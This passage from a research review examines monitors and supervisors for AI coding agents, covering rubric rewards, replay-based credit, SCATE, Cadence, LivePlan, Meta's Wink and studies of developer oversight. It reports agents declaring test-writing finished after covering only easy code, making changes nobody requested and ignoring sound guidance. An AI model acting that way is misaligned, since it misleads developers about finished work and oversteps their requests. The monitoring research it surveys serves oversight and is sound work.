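reward for a successful run = m + (1 − m) × s

The constant m lies between 0.5 and 1. If it is 0.8, failed runs score between 0 and 0.2 and successful ones between 0.8 and 1, so a failed run can never outscore a successful one, however neat it is. Training with the rubric raised the resolve rate on SWE-bench Verified from 36.2% to 38.9% for a 4B agent and from 61.1% to 63.5% for a 30B agent, compared with training on test results alone. It also cut their token use by about a tenth.

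During a real task, the same scorer works on single steps. It adds each candidate action to the run so far, scores the result and passes on the most promising candidates. Han and colleagues compared this with a single run and with several complete runs from which a program picks one:

| Agent and method | Resolve rate | Minutes per issue | Actions executed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, single run | 38.9% | 18.7 | 67 |
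| 4B, several complete runs | 40.2% | 54.1 | 376 |
| 4B, scored actions | 40.7% | 31.6 | 119 |
| 30B, single run | 63.5% | 22.4 | 70 |
| 30B, several complete runs | 69.9% | 63.8 | 392 |
| 30B, scored actions | 71.2% | 36.5 | 128 |

The small agent solved only nine more of the 500 tasks, perhaps because none of its candidate actions were good on the harder ones. For the larger agent, scoring actions gave about the same result as several complete runs in little more than half the time. This is fairly impressive, since the scorer was trained on finished runs but scored unfinished ones. Drift matters less here than with a fixed threshold because the scorer compares candidates at the same step.

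The rubric writer receives the issue's test suite, both in training and during real tasks. Han and colleagues say that it works without knowing the answer, which may mean that it sees only the project's existing tests. If it saw the hidden tests, the rubric could reveal part of the solution and undermine the result.

### Crediting a step by replaying it

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by making actions that lead to good results more likely. In a common version called GRPO, the agent attempts each task several times, and every step in a run gets the same credit, which is the run's result minus the group's average. If three of eight runs pass, the average is 0.375, so each step in a passing run gets 0.625 and each step in a failed run gets −0.375, whether or not that step was useful.

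Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, replace this shared credit at up to four steps per run. Their method restores the sandbox to its state just before the step, has the agent take a different action, and lets it continue to the end. The step's credit is the result of the actual run minus the result of the alternative:

credit = R(actual run) − R(alternative run)

Suppose the agent edited a date parser at step 12 and the run passed. The method returns to step 12, where the agent now edits the function that calls the parser, and this run fails. The original edit gets a credit of 1 − 0 = 1. There are four possible outcomes:

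| Actual run | Alternative run | Credit for the step |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | Fails | 1 |
| Passes | Passes | 0 |
| Fails | Passes | −1 |
| Fails | Fails | 0 |

A single comparison can mislead, because the agent also makes random choices later in the run. If the original edit leads to success 70% of the time and the alternative 30%, the average credit is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, which correctly favours the original. But if the two outcomes are independent, 49% of comparisons give a credit of 1, 42% give 0 and 9% give −1. Training has to average out these errors over thousands of runs.

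Replaying every step would be too expensive, so the method selects those where the agent was uncertain and the action was likely to change something:

priority = uncertainty × (1 + 0.6 × type)

The type score is 0 for reading a file, 0.25 for a focused test, 0.75 for a shell command and 1 for an edit. An edit with an uncertainty of 0.5 gets a priority of 0.8, which puts it ahead of a file read with an uncertainty of 0.7.

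Li and colleagues trained a 14B agent with this method, and it resolved 41.7% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. An agent trained with plain GRPO on the same number of ordinary runs resolved 36.4%. The replays increased training from 188 to 321 hours of GPU time. But plain GRPO reached only 36.7% when given the same training time on the same machines, so the extra computation alone does not explain the gain.

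Li and colleagues also tested whether the alternative runs would be more useful as examples. In a smaller experiment with equal computing time, replacing a run with a better alternative whenever there was one gave 34.4%, using the difference as credit gave 36.2%, and plain GRPO gave 33.3%. In the full-sized experiment, the rubric reward from SWE-TRACE, which they reproduced with the same 14B model, gave 39.1%. Combining it with replay gave 44.9%, so the two signals seem to add different information.

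Replay works only where the sandbox is easy to restore. Li and colleagues used a sandbox without containers and kept only tasks whose tests gave the same results in three consecutive runs, which removed 6.8% of one task collection and 9.4% of another. They also simulated replays that needed more compute, while keeping total compute fixed. The method still outperformed plain GRPO when replays needed twice the normal compute, but not when they needed four times as much. *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses replay to evaluate steps instead of training on them.

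### Rewriting steps with knowledge of the fix

Many open coding agents learn by imitating a stronger model's runs. The usual filter keeps every run that passes the tests, including its detours and lucky guesses, and discards every failed run. *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026) reports that one such stronger model, or teacher, never solved 70.2% of the tasks, so those tasks contributed no examples. The paper uses the developers' fix to build better examples. A guide with access to the fix follows the teacher's work and may rewrite individual steps. Neither the teacher nor the agent in training sees the fix.

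The guide first turns the fix into a graph of things that a programmer would have to find out or do, such as where a value comes from or how to reproduce the bug. A typical task has 18 of these items, and arrows show which must come before which. The progress score of a step is

progress = new items established / items available at that point

An item is available once the run has established everything it depends on. If four items are available and a step establishes one of them, the step scores 0.25. A step that establishes an item too early, for example by planning a fix before finding the cause, scores 0.

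The teacher then writes several continuations of ten steps each. The guide can rewrite one step in a continuation to reach an available item, and the teacher redoes the steps after it. A rewritten step may mention only files and functions that have already appeared in the run, and a judge model checks that the step's reasoning follows from what the run has shown. The method takes the shortest continuation that makes enough progress, keeps its first half and repeats the process. The finished run must still pass the tests.

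A 32B agent trained on these runs resolved 50.4% of SWE-bench Verified, against 39.6% for one trained on the teacher's unedited successes. Its cost per task fell from $0.92 to $0.78. When both agents were trained on the same number of runs, the gain was only 2.8 points. Most of the benefit therefore came from hard tasks that the teacher could solve only with the guide, and less from tidier runs.

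The check on rewritten steps was essential. Without it, the resolve rate fell to 43.2%, apparently because the agent learned to jump to conclusions as if it already had the answer. The guide is not used in the test, so the gain from the full method reflects improvement in the agent itself.

### Choosing the next round of test writing

Some tasks have a useful score available straight away. When an agent writes tests for existing code, a program can measure coverage, the share of lines and branches that the tests execute. A branch is a path the code can take at a decision point. *SCATE* (Gu, Nashid and Mesbah, 2026) introduces a supervisor that uses coverage to counter what the paper calls lazy generation, in which agents test the easy parts of a program and then declare the job finished.

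SCATE does not inspect single steps. It lets the agent complete a whole round of work on one Java class, measures the coverage and picks one of three actions:

- Default has the agent continue with the standard instructions.
- Analysis also gives it a tool that lists poorly covered methods and the paths its tests have missed.
- Stop ends the work on that class.

If new tests fail, do not compile or reduce coverage, SCATE restores the previous version.

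The supervisor is a contextual bandit, a simple learning method that picks the action with the highest expected immediate reward in the current situation. Six numbers describe the situation: the size of the class, its complexity, its links to other code, its line coverage, its branch coverage and the complexity not yet covered. For Default and Analysis, the supervisor predicts the reward as a weighted sum of these numbers and adds a bonus for situations it has rarely encountered. The reward for Stop is always 0, so the supervisor stops when it predicts a negative reward for both other actions.

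After a round that improves coverage, the reward is

reward = g × (1 + ln(1 + c)) − cost in dollars

Here g is the share of uncovered code that the round covered, averaged over lines and branches, and c is the complexity newly covered. Raising line coverage from 80% to 90% covers half of the remaining lines, and raising branch coverage from 60% to 70% covers a quarter of the remaining branches, so g is 0.375. If c is 10 and the round cost $0.08, the reward is 0.375 × 3.40 − 0.08, or about 1.19. If a round brings no improvement, its reward is −0.5 minus its cost.

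Gu and colleagues trained the supervisor on 40 complex classes and tested it on 80 others, with Gemini CLI as the agent:

| Method | Line coverage | Branch coverage | Cost per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| One default round | 50.5% | 43.8% | $0.079 |
| Eight default rounds | 77.3% | 70.2% | $0.797 |
| Eight analysis rounds | 74.7% | 67.5% | $0.567 |
| SCATE, 7.9 rounds on average | 82.8% | 74.7% | $0.693 |

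The 32.3-point gain in line coverage is measured against one round. Most of it comes from sending the agent back to work, since eight default rounds add 26.8 points. SCATE's choices add another 5.5 points at a slightly lower cost. Its tests also detected 64.7% of the faults that a program had planted in the code, compared with 59.6% for eight default rounds. Line coverage doesn't measure fault detection, because a test can execute a line without checking that the result is right.

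With Claude Code as the agent, by contrast, SCATE stopped early on 95% of the classes, after an average of 2.1 rounds. Claude Code covered 84.3% of lines in its first round, which left less to gain, and each round cost about $0.54 instead of $0.09. A round that newly covers code with a complexity of 3 has to cover about 23% of the remaining code to offset a cost of $0.54, but only 4% to offset $0.09. The early stops therefore result partly from the decision to treat one dollar as equal to one unit of coverage reward. A team that cared more about missed bugs could lower the weight on cost and would probably get longer runs.

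Line coverage with Claude Code still rose to 90.3%, and branch coverage rose from 79.0% to 84.9%. Gu and colleagues compared these results only with a single unsupervised round, so a second unsupervised round might have produced much of the gain. It is also unclear how much of the remaining 15% of branches Claude Code would have covered if SCATE had let it continue.

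## When stepping in helps and when it does harm

The same supervisor can help an agent that often fails and harm one that rarely does, because the second agent has fewer failing runs to rescue and more successful runs to spoil.

### The break-even failure rate

Suppose a share p of an agent's runs would fail without a supervisor. The supervisor rescues a share r of these runs, the recovery rate, and spoils a share d of the others, the disruption rate. With the supervisor, the agent succeeds in the sound runs that survive and the failing runs that recover:

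success with supervisor = (1 − p)(1 − d) + p·r

The agent alone succeeds in 1 − p of its runs. Subtracting this gives the effect of the supervisor:

change = p·r − (1 − p)·d

The change is positive when p·r is larger than (1 − p)·d, which rearranges to

p > d / (r + d)

If a supervisor rescues 20% of failing runs and spoils 10% of sound ones, it helps only when the agent would fail more than 33% of the time without it (0.1 / 0.3). It would raise the success rate of an agent that fails half the time by 5 percentage points, and lower that of an agent that fails a fifth of the time by 4.

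The formula is arithmetic, so it always holds when p, r and d come from the same runs. To forecast results on other tasks, someone has to measure r and d on a few tasks and assume they will stay the same on the others.

### An accurate critic that did harm

The condition comes from a February 2026 paper on why predicting an agent's failures accurately may not prevent them. The researchers trained a small critic model (0.6 billion parameters) to estimate the risk that an action would lead to failure. In offline tests, given one failing and one successful case, the critic assigned the higher risk to the failing one about 94% of the time. It then supervised three agents, built on Qwen-3-8B, GLM-4.7 and MiniMax-M2.1. When the estimated risk was above a threshold, the system either discarded the step or let it stand, and in both cases sent the agent a short message that the critic predicted failure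 and that the agent should reconsider.

None of the three main benchmarks involved programming. HotPotQA has questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles, GAIA has tasks for general assistants, and ALFWorld has household chores in a text-based simulation. A small extra test used 30 programming tasks from SWE-bench Lite, but the models wrote a single patch for each, without tools or further steps. Qwen-3-8B resolved 10.0% of them alone and 7.8% or 10.0% with the critic, a difference that could easily be due to chance. MiniMax-M2.1 resolved none, with or without the critic.

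On HotPotQA, the critic cut MiniMax-M2.1's success rate from 64.0% to 38.0%, while GLM-4.7 lost at most about 4 points. All three agents did worse on GAIA. The clearest gain was on ALFWorld, where Qwen-3-8B rose from 5.8% to 8.6%.

One set of 100 HotPotQA questions illustrates the condition. Qwen-3-8B failed 42 of them alone. The critic's interventions corrected 7 of those failures (r = 0.17) but turned 11 of the 58 successes into failures (d = 0.19). At those rates, stepping in helps only if the agent fails more than 53% of questions alone. It failed 42%, so the interventions lowered its score by 4 points.

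The harm on HotPotQA came entirely from interventions at the first two steps of runs where the agent already had the right answer. In one run, the question was which star of the sitcom *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2*. The agent had the answer immediately, but after the critic's warning it started searching, which set off more warnings, and it used up all 18 steps without answering. With MiniMax-M2.1, the share of questions left unanswered rose from 3.3% to 46.1%.

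The researchers also estimated what a perfect critic would achieve by counting only interventions in runs that had failed without one. This sets d to zero, so the gain is p·r. They conclude that the gain would be about 1 to 3 points even in favourable conditions, although their detailed results for HotPotQA are higher, between 4.0 and 7.7 points. Both estimates are low because the agents seldom recovered after a warning, even a justified one.

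The paper advises developers to test a supervisor on 50 to 100 tasks first, with and without interventions, and to use it only if the failure rate is clearly above break-even. It also recommends not intervening in the first two steps. If d is larger than r, it favors running the agent more than once and choosing the best result.

A pilot is sensible, but 50 tasks give only a rough estimate. If the agent fails 25 of them and the true recovery rate is 20%, the measured rate could easily fall between 4% and 36%. The advice on timing may not suit every task, since the gain on ALFWorld disappeared when the critic could intervene only late in a run.

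The paper's pooled rates also warrant caution. Its combined counts for MiniMax-M2.1 show 61 rescued runs and 62 spoiled ones, and these nearly equal numbers do not fit a 26-point drop. The counts from individual question sets are a better guide.

### Rescued and broken runs with LivePlan

Liu and colleagues counted both kinds of run for coding agents. Their strongest agent, MiniMax-M2.5, failed about 125 of the 264 Python tasks in SWE-bench Pro without a supervisor (calculated from the paper's totals), so p was 47%. The table applies the condition to LivePlan, an advisor that checked every five steps, and SAGE, which restarts a finished run with a new plan. The last row compares two unsupervised runs.

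| Method | Rescued | Broken | r | d | Break-even failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | 16 | 22 | 12.8% | 15.8% | 55% |
| Advisor every five steps | 22 | 17 | 17.6% | 12.2% | 41% |
| LivePlan | 21 | 7 | 16.8% | 5.0% | 23% |
| Second unsupervised run | 15 | 15 | 12.0% | 10.8% | 47% |

SAGE lowered the resolve rate because this agent didn't fail often enough for SAGE's interventions to help overall. LivePlan and the five-step advisor saved almost the same number of runs that would have failed, but LivePlan did better overall because it caused ten fewer failures in runs that would have succeeded.

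Frequent advice can make a run fail if the advisor misreads the agent's progress. In one task from Open Library, an online book catalogue, DeepSeek-V3 had just opened the code that contained the bug when the five-step advisor checked in. The advisor wrongly concluded that the agent had not found the bug and told it to keep exploring. It suggested a patch five steps later, but by then the agent had decided to stop.

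Chance inflates the counts of both rescued and broken runs. Two unsupervised runs had the same outcome on 234 of the 264 tasks, with 124 successes and 110 failures. On the other 30, the agent succeeded once and failed once, so a supervisor that did nothing would seem to rescue about 15 runs and break about 15. LivePlan's stock messages, without the advisor, rescued 15 and broke 15.

LivePlan's seven broken runs are fewer than chance alone would produce, probably because it made the agent more reliable on tasks the agent could solve only some of the time. On the 30 unstable tasks, LivePlan succeeded 21 times, while each unsupervised run succeeded 15 times. If the chance of success on each of these tasks were 50%, 21 or more successes would occur only about 2% of the time. On the 234 stable tasks, LivePlan raised successes from 124 to 132. Its net gain of 14 tasks therefore consists of about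 eight that the agent had failed twice, after subtracting losses, and six from succeeding more often on the unstable tasks.

The break-even rate of 23% does not carry over to other tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, LivePlan rescued 28 of MiniMax-M2.5's failing runs and broke 7 that would have succeeded. The agent succeeded far more often there, so the 7 broken runs were a smaller share of its successes, and the break-even rate was only about 8%.

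### Stronger agents leave less to gain

Wang and colleagues tested Cadence, which adjusts how often it inspects a run and can discard a step, with three coding agents. GPT-5.2 was always the supervisor, and the tasks came from SWE-bench Lite:

| Agent | Alone | With Cadence | Gain in points | Gain as a share of failures | Inspections per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.00% | 42.33% | 25.33 | 31% | 5.9 |
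| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 37.67% | 52.67% | 15.00 | 24% | 7.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 48.33% | 53.00% | 4.67 | 9% | 3.2 |

A lower failure rate explains only part of the decline. If Cadence had turned a net 31% of GPT-5-mini's failures into successes, as it did with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the gain would have been about 16 points. Wang and colleagues partly attribute the difference to shorter runs, which give the supervisor fewer chances to inspect. GPT-5-mini took 27 steps per task under supervision, compared with 60 for Qwen3-Coder.

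The supervisor's own ability may be another limit. Qwen3-Coder and GPT-5-mini started 11 points apart but both finished at about 53%. The remaining tasks may have been too hard for the supervisor, GPT-5.2, to diagnose, but three agents are too few to tell.

Gains also depend on the tasks. *RIPPLE* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training agents to correct themselves, includes a comparison in which Qwen3.5-27B worked with a strong critic. Alone, the agent resolved 50.8% of tasks on SWE-bench Pro and 74.6% on SWE-bench Verified. The critic added 7.6 points on Pro but only 1.8 on Verified. Without supervision, the agent went off course in a way that still seemed correctable in 43.6% of runs on Pro, compared with 17.8% on Verified.

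Some mistakes need no intervention. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,403 errors agents made on web and desktop tasks and found that the agents recovered from 725 without help. The share may differ in programming, but a supervisor that reacts to every error will spend much of its effort on problems the agent would have solved anyway.

The coding agents in these studies are much weaker than the strongest agents of late 2026. With LivePlan, MiniMax-M2.5 resolved 57.95% of the Python tasks in SWE-bench Pro and 79.20% of SWE-bench Verified. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June and has since replaced, scored 80.0% on Pro and 95.0% on Verified, according to figures collected by R&D World (2026). The Pro scores cover different sets of tasks, but the gap is large.

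For such agents the condition is demanding. Another way to write it is

r / d > (1 − p) / p

At a failure rate of 47%, r only has to be slightly larger than d. At 20%, it has to be more than four times as large, and at 5%, more than 19 times. A supervisor for Fable 5 on SWE-bench Verified would do more harm than good unless it broke almost no sound runs.

Bad advice can hurt strong agents too. *XYEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) added to each task a plausible but wrong suggestion written by a model that had seen the correct fix. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Opus 4.8's score fell from 90.0% to 75.5% and GPT 5.5's from 80.5% to 64.0%. Gemini 3.7 Flash lost 8 points there, but on SWE-bench Pro it did slightly better with the wrong suggestions than without them.

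The suggestions came from a simulated user at the start of the task, and an agent may trust a user more than a supervisor, so the results give only a rough idea of the risk. Opus 4.8's score fell by about 16%. If a supervisor gave it equally harmful advice in one run out of ten and did no other damage, d would be about 1.6%. With a failure rate of 10%, the supervisor would have to rescue more than 14% of the failing runs to break even.

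Supervision may help more on harder work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of its employees. Supervision would pass the break-even point more easily when the failure rate is high, provided that the supervisor understood the work well enough to help.

### Why supervised runs still fail

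Cadence supervised Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent in mini-swe-agent and Moatless, and 354 of these runs failed. Wang and colleagues set aside the runs that had run out of steps and looked for the main cause of failure in each of the other 284. They blamed the agent only if Cadence had given correct guidance in time and the agent had not carried it out. Two researchers made this judgment independently and agreed almost every time.

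| Main cause | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor misdiagnosed the bug | 76 | 26.8% |
| Supervisor found the cause but gave poor guidance | 65 | 22.9% |
| Run ended before the first inspection | 23 | 8.1% |
| Agent followed sound guidance only in part | 112 | 39.4% |
| Agent ignored sound guidance | 8 | 2.8% |

In some of the misdiagnoses, Cadence looked in the wrong part of the code or noticed only a superficial cause. The poor guidance was either faulty or too abstract to use. All the late inspections occurred in Moatless.

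Agents almost never ignored sound guidance, but they often lost track of it over the following steps. If the guidance was also sound in the 112 successful runs where an intervention was decisive, agents turned sound guidance into a correct patch in 112 of 232 cases, just under half. Many of these runs would have failed even with a supervisor whose judgment was perfect.

Liu and colleagues found the same weakness with LivePlan. In nearly all the runs that LivePlan broke, the advice matched the developers' fix, but the agent didn't follow it properly. Both research groups made these judgments after the fact, so they may have blamed agents for failing to follow advice that was correct but hard to apply.

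Training can make an agent better at correcting its own course. Xu and colleagues taught Qwen3.5-27B to write its own critiques during a run, and gave it separate credit for noticing a problem, diagnosing it and acting on the diagnosis. In test situations where a run had gone off course, its next actions followed the correct diagnosis in 74.8% of cases, compared with 58.6% for an agent trained only on test results. Without a supervisor, the self-critiquing agent resolved 57.3% of SWE-bench Pro, close to the 58.4% that the original agent resolved with a strong critic.

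### Why coding studies found larger gains

Cadence's gain of 25 points is far above the February paper's ceiling of a few points. The two cases differed most in r, and the content of the interventions probably accounts for much of that difference. The agents' failure rates cannot explain the gap in gains. Qwen-3-8B failed 94% of the ALFWorld tasks, more than Gemini 2.5 Flash failed on SWE-bench Lite, yet Qwen's best gain was only 2.8 points.

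The perfect critic in the February paper correctly predicted which runs would fail, but it could give the agent only a general warning, without identifying what was wrong. The researchers also tried longer messages, but the agent's own model wrote them, so they contained little the agent could not have worked out itself. These messages helped Qwen-3-8B a little, though it still did worse than without a critic, and they reduced MiniMax-M2.1's success rate further, from 36.7% to 24.7%. Cadence and LivePlan instead use a stronger model that can identify a specific mistake.

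Xu and colleagues isolated the effect of the message. They stopped runs that had gone off course and continued each one from the same point, with the same code and remaining budget, changing only the critique in the prompt. They counted a run as recovered if the agent repaired at least one failing test within eight turns and repaired more tests than it broke, which is a looser standard than resolving the task.

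| Critique | Recovery | Tests newly broken |
|---|---|---|
| Specific diagnosis and direction | 62.9% | 2.4% |
| None | 39.8% | 6.8% |
| Generic, with the same length and style | 42.0% | 6.1% |
| Direction only | 55.4% | 4.1% |
| Evidence only | 44.7% | 5.7% |
| Specific, but five turns late | 46.0% | 8.5% |
| Specific, but in the wrong direction | 25.6% | 18.9% |

A specific critique raised the recovery rate by 23.1 points, compared with 2.2 for a generic one. Most of the benefit came from telling the agent where to go next rather than from pointing out the evidence. A critique that arrived five turns late kept only about a quarter of the benefit, which is a concern for supervisors that work in the background. A confident but wrong critique was much worse than no critique.

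The agent in this experiment had learned to act on critiques, and Xu and colleagues chose situations from which it could still recover. Other agents would probably respond less well to good advice. The result is still consistent with the LivePlan finding that stock messages changed MiniMax-M2.5's results no more than a second run would have.

The length of a run also affects whether stepping in helps. A HotPotQA agent may have the right answer at its first step, when a warning can only do harm. A coding agent rarely has a finished patch that early. Under their standard settings, neither Cadence nor LivePlan's advisor intervenes before step 5, so both avoided the steps where the February paper's critic did all of its harm on HotPotQA.

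Advice that is known to be right can help a coding agent. In *The Tasteful Agent* (2026), an agent built on Qwen3.6-27B did significantly better on 41 SWE-bench Pro tasks when it received correct advice at the start (p ≤ 0.004). Cadence had to work out its advice from unfinished runs, and in half of the 284 failures it got either the diagnosis or the remedy wrong.

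## Supervision in everyday software work

Researchers tested Cadence and LivePlan on benchmark tasks, which start from a fixed issue and end with hidden tests. In everyday programming, the developer may change the request halfway through and often has no complete set of tests. Meta has tried a supervisor called Wink under these conditions, where it monitors a coding assistant used by thousands of the company's developers (Nanda et al., February 2026).

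### What goes wrong at Meta

The assistant is an extension for the code editor VS Code. Developers use it to explain, write and review code, and they can mark its work with Like or Dislike. Nanda and colleagues studied hundreds of disliked runs and sorted the problems into three classes:

- Specification drift means that the agent departs from the request. It either fails to follow instructions or makes changes that the developer did not ask for.
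- Reasoning problems are loops, such as making the same or a similar tool call three or more times in a row.
- Tool call failures are repeated mistakes in using tools, such as leaving out a required argument, which the agent does not correct.

To find out how common these problems were, Nanda and colleagues had a language model check about 42,800 runs from five weeks of ordinary use:

| Problem | Share of runs |
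|---|---|
| Did not follow instructions | 15.95% |
| Made unrequested changes | 6.62% |
| Got stuck in a loop | 5.21% |
| Repeatedly failed to use tools properly | 14.02% |
| At least one of these | 29.2% |

The total of 29.2% is an estimate. Nanda and colleagues required at least 80% of the model's detections to be correct, so up to a fifth of the flagged runs may have been flagged by mistake. They don't report how many problems the model missed. A flagged run may also have succeeded, since an agent can repeat a few calls and still finish the job.

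A stronger model reduced only some of the problems. Agents using Claude Opus 4.5 failed to follow instructions in 13.19% of runs, compared with 18.69% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. But loops rose from 2.18% with Sonnet to 3.59% with Opus, and tool call failures stayed at about 11%. Developers may have given Opus harder tasks, which could explain some of the loops. Both models date from 2025, so the mix of problems has probably changed since.

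### How Wink corrects a run

At each of Wink's background inspections, a language model reads the run so far and the list of problems, then decides whether any of them has occurred. If one has, Wink generates guidance from stored instructions for that problem, mostly as a list of things to do and to avoid. The agent receives this guidance marked as a system reminder, and the developer doesn't see it.

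In one example, a developer asked for a thorough code review with a particular tool, but the agent began collecting the changes and reading the code itself. Wink detected this and told the agent which tool to call and which setting to use, and the agent then ran the review as requested. In another, the agent used the wrong command to run some tests, and Wink told it to run a setup script first.

Neither correction required Wink to understand a bug. Wink compares what the agent does with what the developer asked for, and looks for loops and misused tools. It has no category for a patch that follows the instructions but contains a mistake, so it would probably have missed the faulty fix for Django issue 11179. One advantage of its narrower job is that Wink can stay silent when it finds nothing wrong, whereas Cadence gives advice at every inspection.

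### Recovery after an intervention

For their first evaluation, Nanda and colleagues collected 10,554 conversations in which Wink had intervened. A language model judged each conversation from the steps before the intervention, the guidance and the next 15 steps. It counted the agent as recovered if the problem did not recur and the agent was clearly making progress. The recovery rate r in the break-even formula instead counts failing runs that end in success.

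| Problem | Recovered after one intervention | Recovered after several |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning problems | 94.29% of 963 | 73.78% of 2,414 |
| Tool call failures | 91.63% of 2,604 | 87.92% of 1,531 |
| Specification drift | 87.83% of 1,627 | 78.52% of 1,415 |
| All | 90.93% of 5,194 | 79.07% of 5,360 |

There was no control group, so these figures don't show how many agents would have recovered without Wink's guidance. The number could be large, since Duan and colleagues found that agents on web and desktop tasks recovered from about half of their errors without help. The judge would also have counted agents that recovered before the guidance arrived.

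Splitting the conversations by number of interventions also makes the first column look better. Wink intervenes a second time only if it finds another problem or the same one again, so conversations where the first intervention fails are likely to end up in the second column. Combining the columns avoids this and gives a recovery rate of about 85%.

The judge also made mistakes. Nanda and colleagues checked dozens of its verdicts by hand and found that 85.71% of the recoveries it reported were real. At that accuracy, the confirmed share would fall from 85% to about 73%. The true share could be higher, because the judge marked doubtful cases as not recovered.

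Four members of the team then read a random sample of conversations to see why agents did or did not recover. Of the agents that did not recover, 37% ignored the guidance, 22% ended the task too early and 19% ran into broken tools or editor faults. The rest faced difficult merge conflicts or misjudged their own state.

With Cadence, agents ignored sound guidance in only 8 of 284 failed runs. Agents may have ignored Wink more often partly because its guidance was delayed. But Wang and colleagues counted only cases where the guidance was right, while some of the agents that ignored Wink may have had good reason to.

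### Comparisons with and without correction

The second evaluation does have an untreated group. Wink inspected part of the live traffic every five steps and sent corrections when it found problems, except in a random subset of runs, where it only recorded the problems.

| | Runs | Checks | Checks that found a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection only | 711 | 3,864 | 18.61% |
| Detection and correction | 759 | 4,168 | 15.14% |

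Correction reduced the share of checks that found a problem by nearly a fifth. It can't prevent the first problem in a run, so its effect on the rest of the run was probably larger.

The result is less certain than its low p-value (0.00003) suggests. The statistical test treated every check as independent, but an average run had more than five checks, and each one covered the whole run up to that point, so one long loop could count several times. In the corrected runs, the model also read Wink's earlier guidance, which may have influenced its verdicts.

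The third evaluation was a randomised test that lasted 15 days. Half of the live traffic had Wink switched on and half did not.

| Measure | Change with Wink | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tool calls that failed | −4.2% | 0.0096 |
| Tokens per session | −5.3% | 0.003 |
| Engineer interventions per session | −4.2% | 0.014 |
| Agent's working time per session | −4.3% | 0.073 |

The first three changes are statistically significant but small. The share of failed tool calls fell from 5.29% to 5.07%, or about two fewer failures per thousand calls.

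The averages include many sessions in which Wink found nothing to correct, so they understate its effect where it did intervene. If Wink intervened in 30% of sessions, and those sessions normally used as many tokens as the others, an overall saving of 5.3% would mean a saving of about 18% in those sessions. The real figure is probably lower, because sessions with problems tend to be long and use more tokens. Nanda and colleagues don't say whether the token count includes Wink's own inspections.

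The drop in engineer interventions is the most interesting result because it reflects what developers did rather than a model's assessment of the run. Developers could not see Wink's guidance, so knowing that a supervisor was present is unlikely to explain the drop. Interventions fell even though some corrections led to more of them, because the agent sometimes stopped to ask the developer what to do when Wink pointed out specification drift.

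None of the three evaluations measured whether the code was correct. An agent that stops looping and then submits a faulty patch would still count as recovered, use fewer tokens and perhaps need less attention. On benchmark tasks, Asawa and colleagues' untrained advisor also shortened runs but lowered the resolve rate. Without data on correctness, nobody can calculate how many runs Wink rescued or spoiled, or whether the failure rate of Meta's assistant is above the break-even point.

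### How closely developers watch

Interviews suggest that many developers do not watch every step an agent takes, which makes Wink more important. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports on interviews with 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025. Most never made a point of reading the agent's reasoning while it worked, and the few who looked usually skimmed. They put their effort into setting limits and agreeing on a plan beforehand, and into reviewing the code afterwards.

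Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that developers watched so little because they gave agents small tasks that finished quickly. Developers noticed problems mainly through rough signs, such as a run that took unusually long. Correcting an agent midway also worked poorly for some. One developer found that an agent did not recover after being redirected, and preferred to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again.

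In *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), Park, Arvi and colleagues observed 19 developers working with agents for about 40 minutes each, then asked them to draw their workflow. The developers treated monitoring and waiting as separate stages and moved back and forth between them. While waiting, some planned the next task, and one mentioned watching YouTube. The developers shared their screens and thought aloud during the sessions, which may have made them more attentive than usual.

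*Beyond the Prompt* (2026), a study based on screen recordings of ten developers, warns that monitoring time may overstate attention, because a developer can leave the agent's window open and look elsewhere.

Developers seem to look more carefully when there is something substantial to check. *Rasoi* (2026) presents a tool that shows how an agent has changed a program's structure. Developers opened it mainly after large changes or failed debugging attempts, and 8 of the 12 participants agreed that it was most useful at specific moments. Developers can also keep tight control over an agent without watching it constantly. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) reports that experienced developers kept control by planning with agents, steering them and editing their output.

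Some developers have built their own supervisors. In Reddit discussions, Park and colleagues found one developer who used other agents to detect when an agent was stuck and help it. Another had set up the scaffold to run the most relevant test after every edit, so that the agent learned about a failure before building on it. The second method doesn't need a language model to judge each step, but it works only where a suitable test already exists.

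### Why a survey found more watching

A larger survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), reported in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, gives a different impression. Of the 203 coding agent users surveyed in August and September 2026, 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed.

The two results may be compatible. A developer who glances at the screen a few times an hour could honestly say that they watch and step in when needed. The interviewers asked people to describe how they worked, which makes it easier to tell a glance from close monitoring. Survey respondents may also favour answers that sound responsible.

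The samples differed as well. Twelve of the 17 people interviewed worked at Microsoft, the researchers' employer, and 13 had at least seven years of programming experience. All 17 used agents regularly and may have learned to divide work into small, safe pieces. Wu and colleagues recruited mainly through LinkedIn and the paid research site Prolific. Nearly a third of their respondents were freelance or independent developers, and the largest group had three to five years of experience. Developers like these may have more reason to watch what their agents do.

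Agents also took on longer tasks in the year between the studies. The effect on the results is unclear, because a longer run gives the developer more to watch but also more reason to do something else. Neither sample represents developers in general, and 17 interviews are too few to estimate a percentage.

The survey is more informative about why people step in. The most common reason, which 65% selected, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was going in the wrong direction. A wrong or overcomplicated approach came next with 54%, followed by changes beyond the request with 51%. Only 34% stepped in because the agent was about to run a risky command. Specification drift, the most common problem at Meta, overlaps heavily with these top three reasons, so Wink appears to check for the right problems.

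Supervising is also tiring. In the survey, 83% of respondents said agents reduced their workload, but 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. An automatic supervisor could take over some of this work, but someone would still have to understand code they had not written, the task respondents most often found demanding.

### When developers want to be asked

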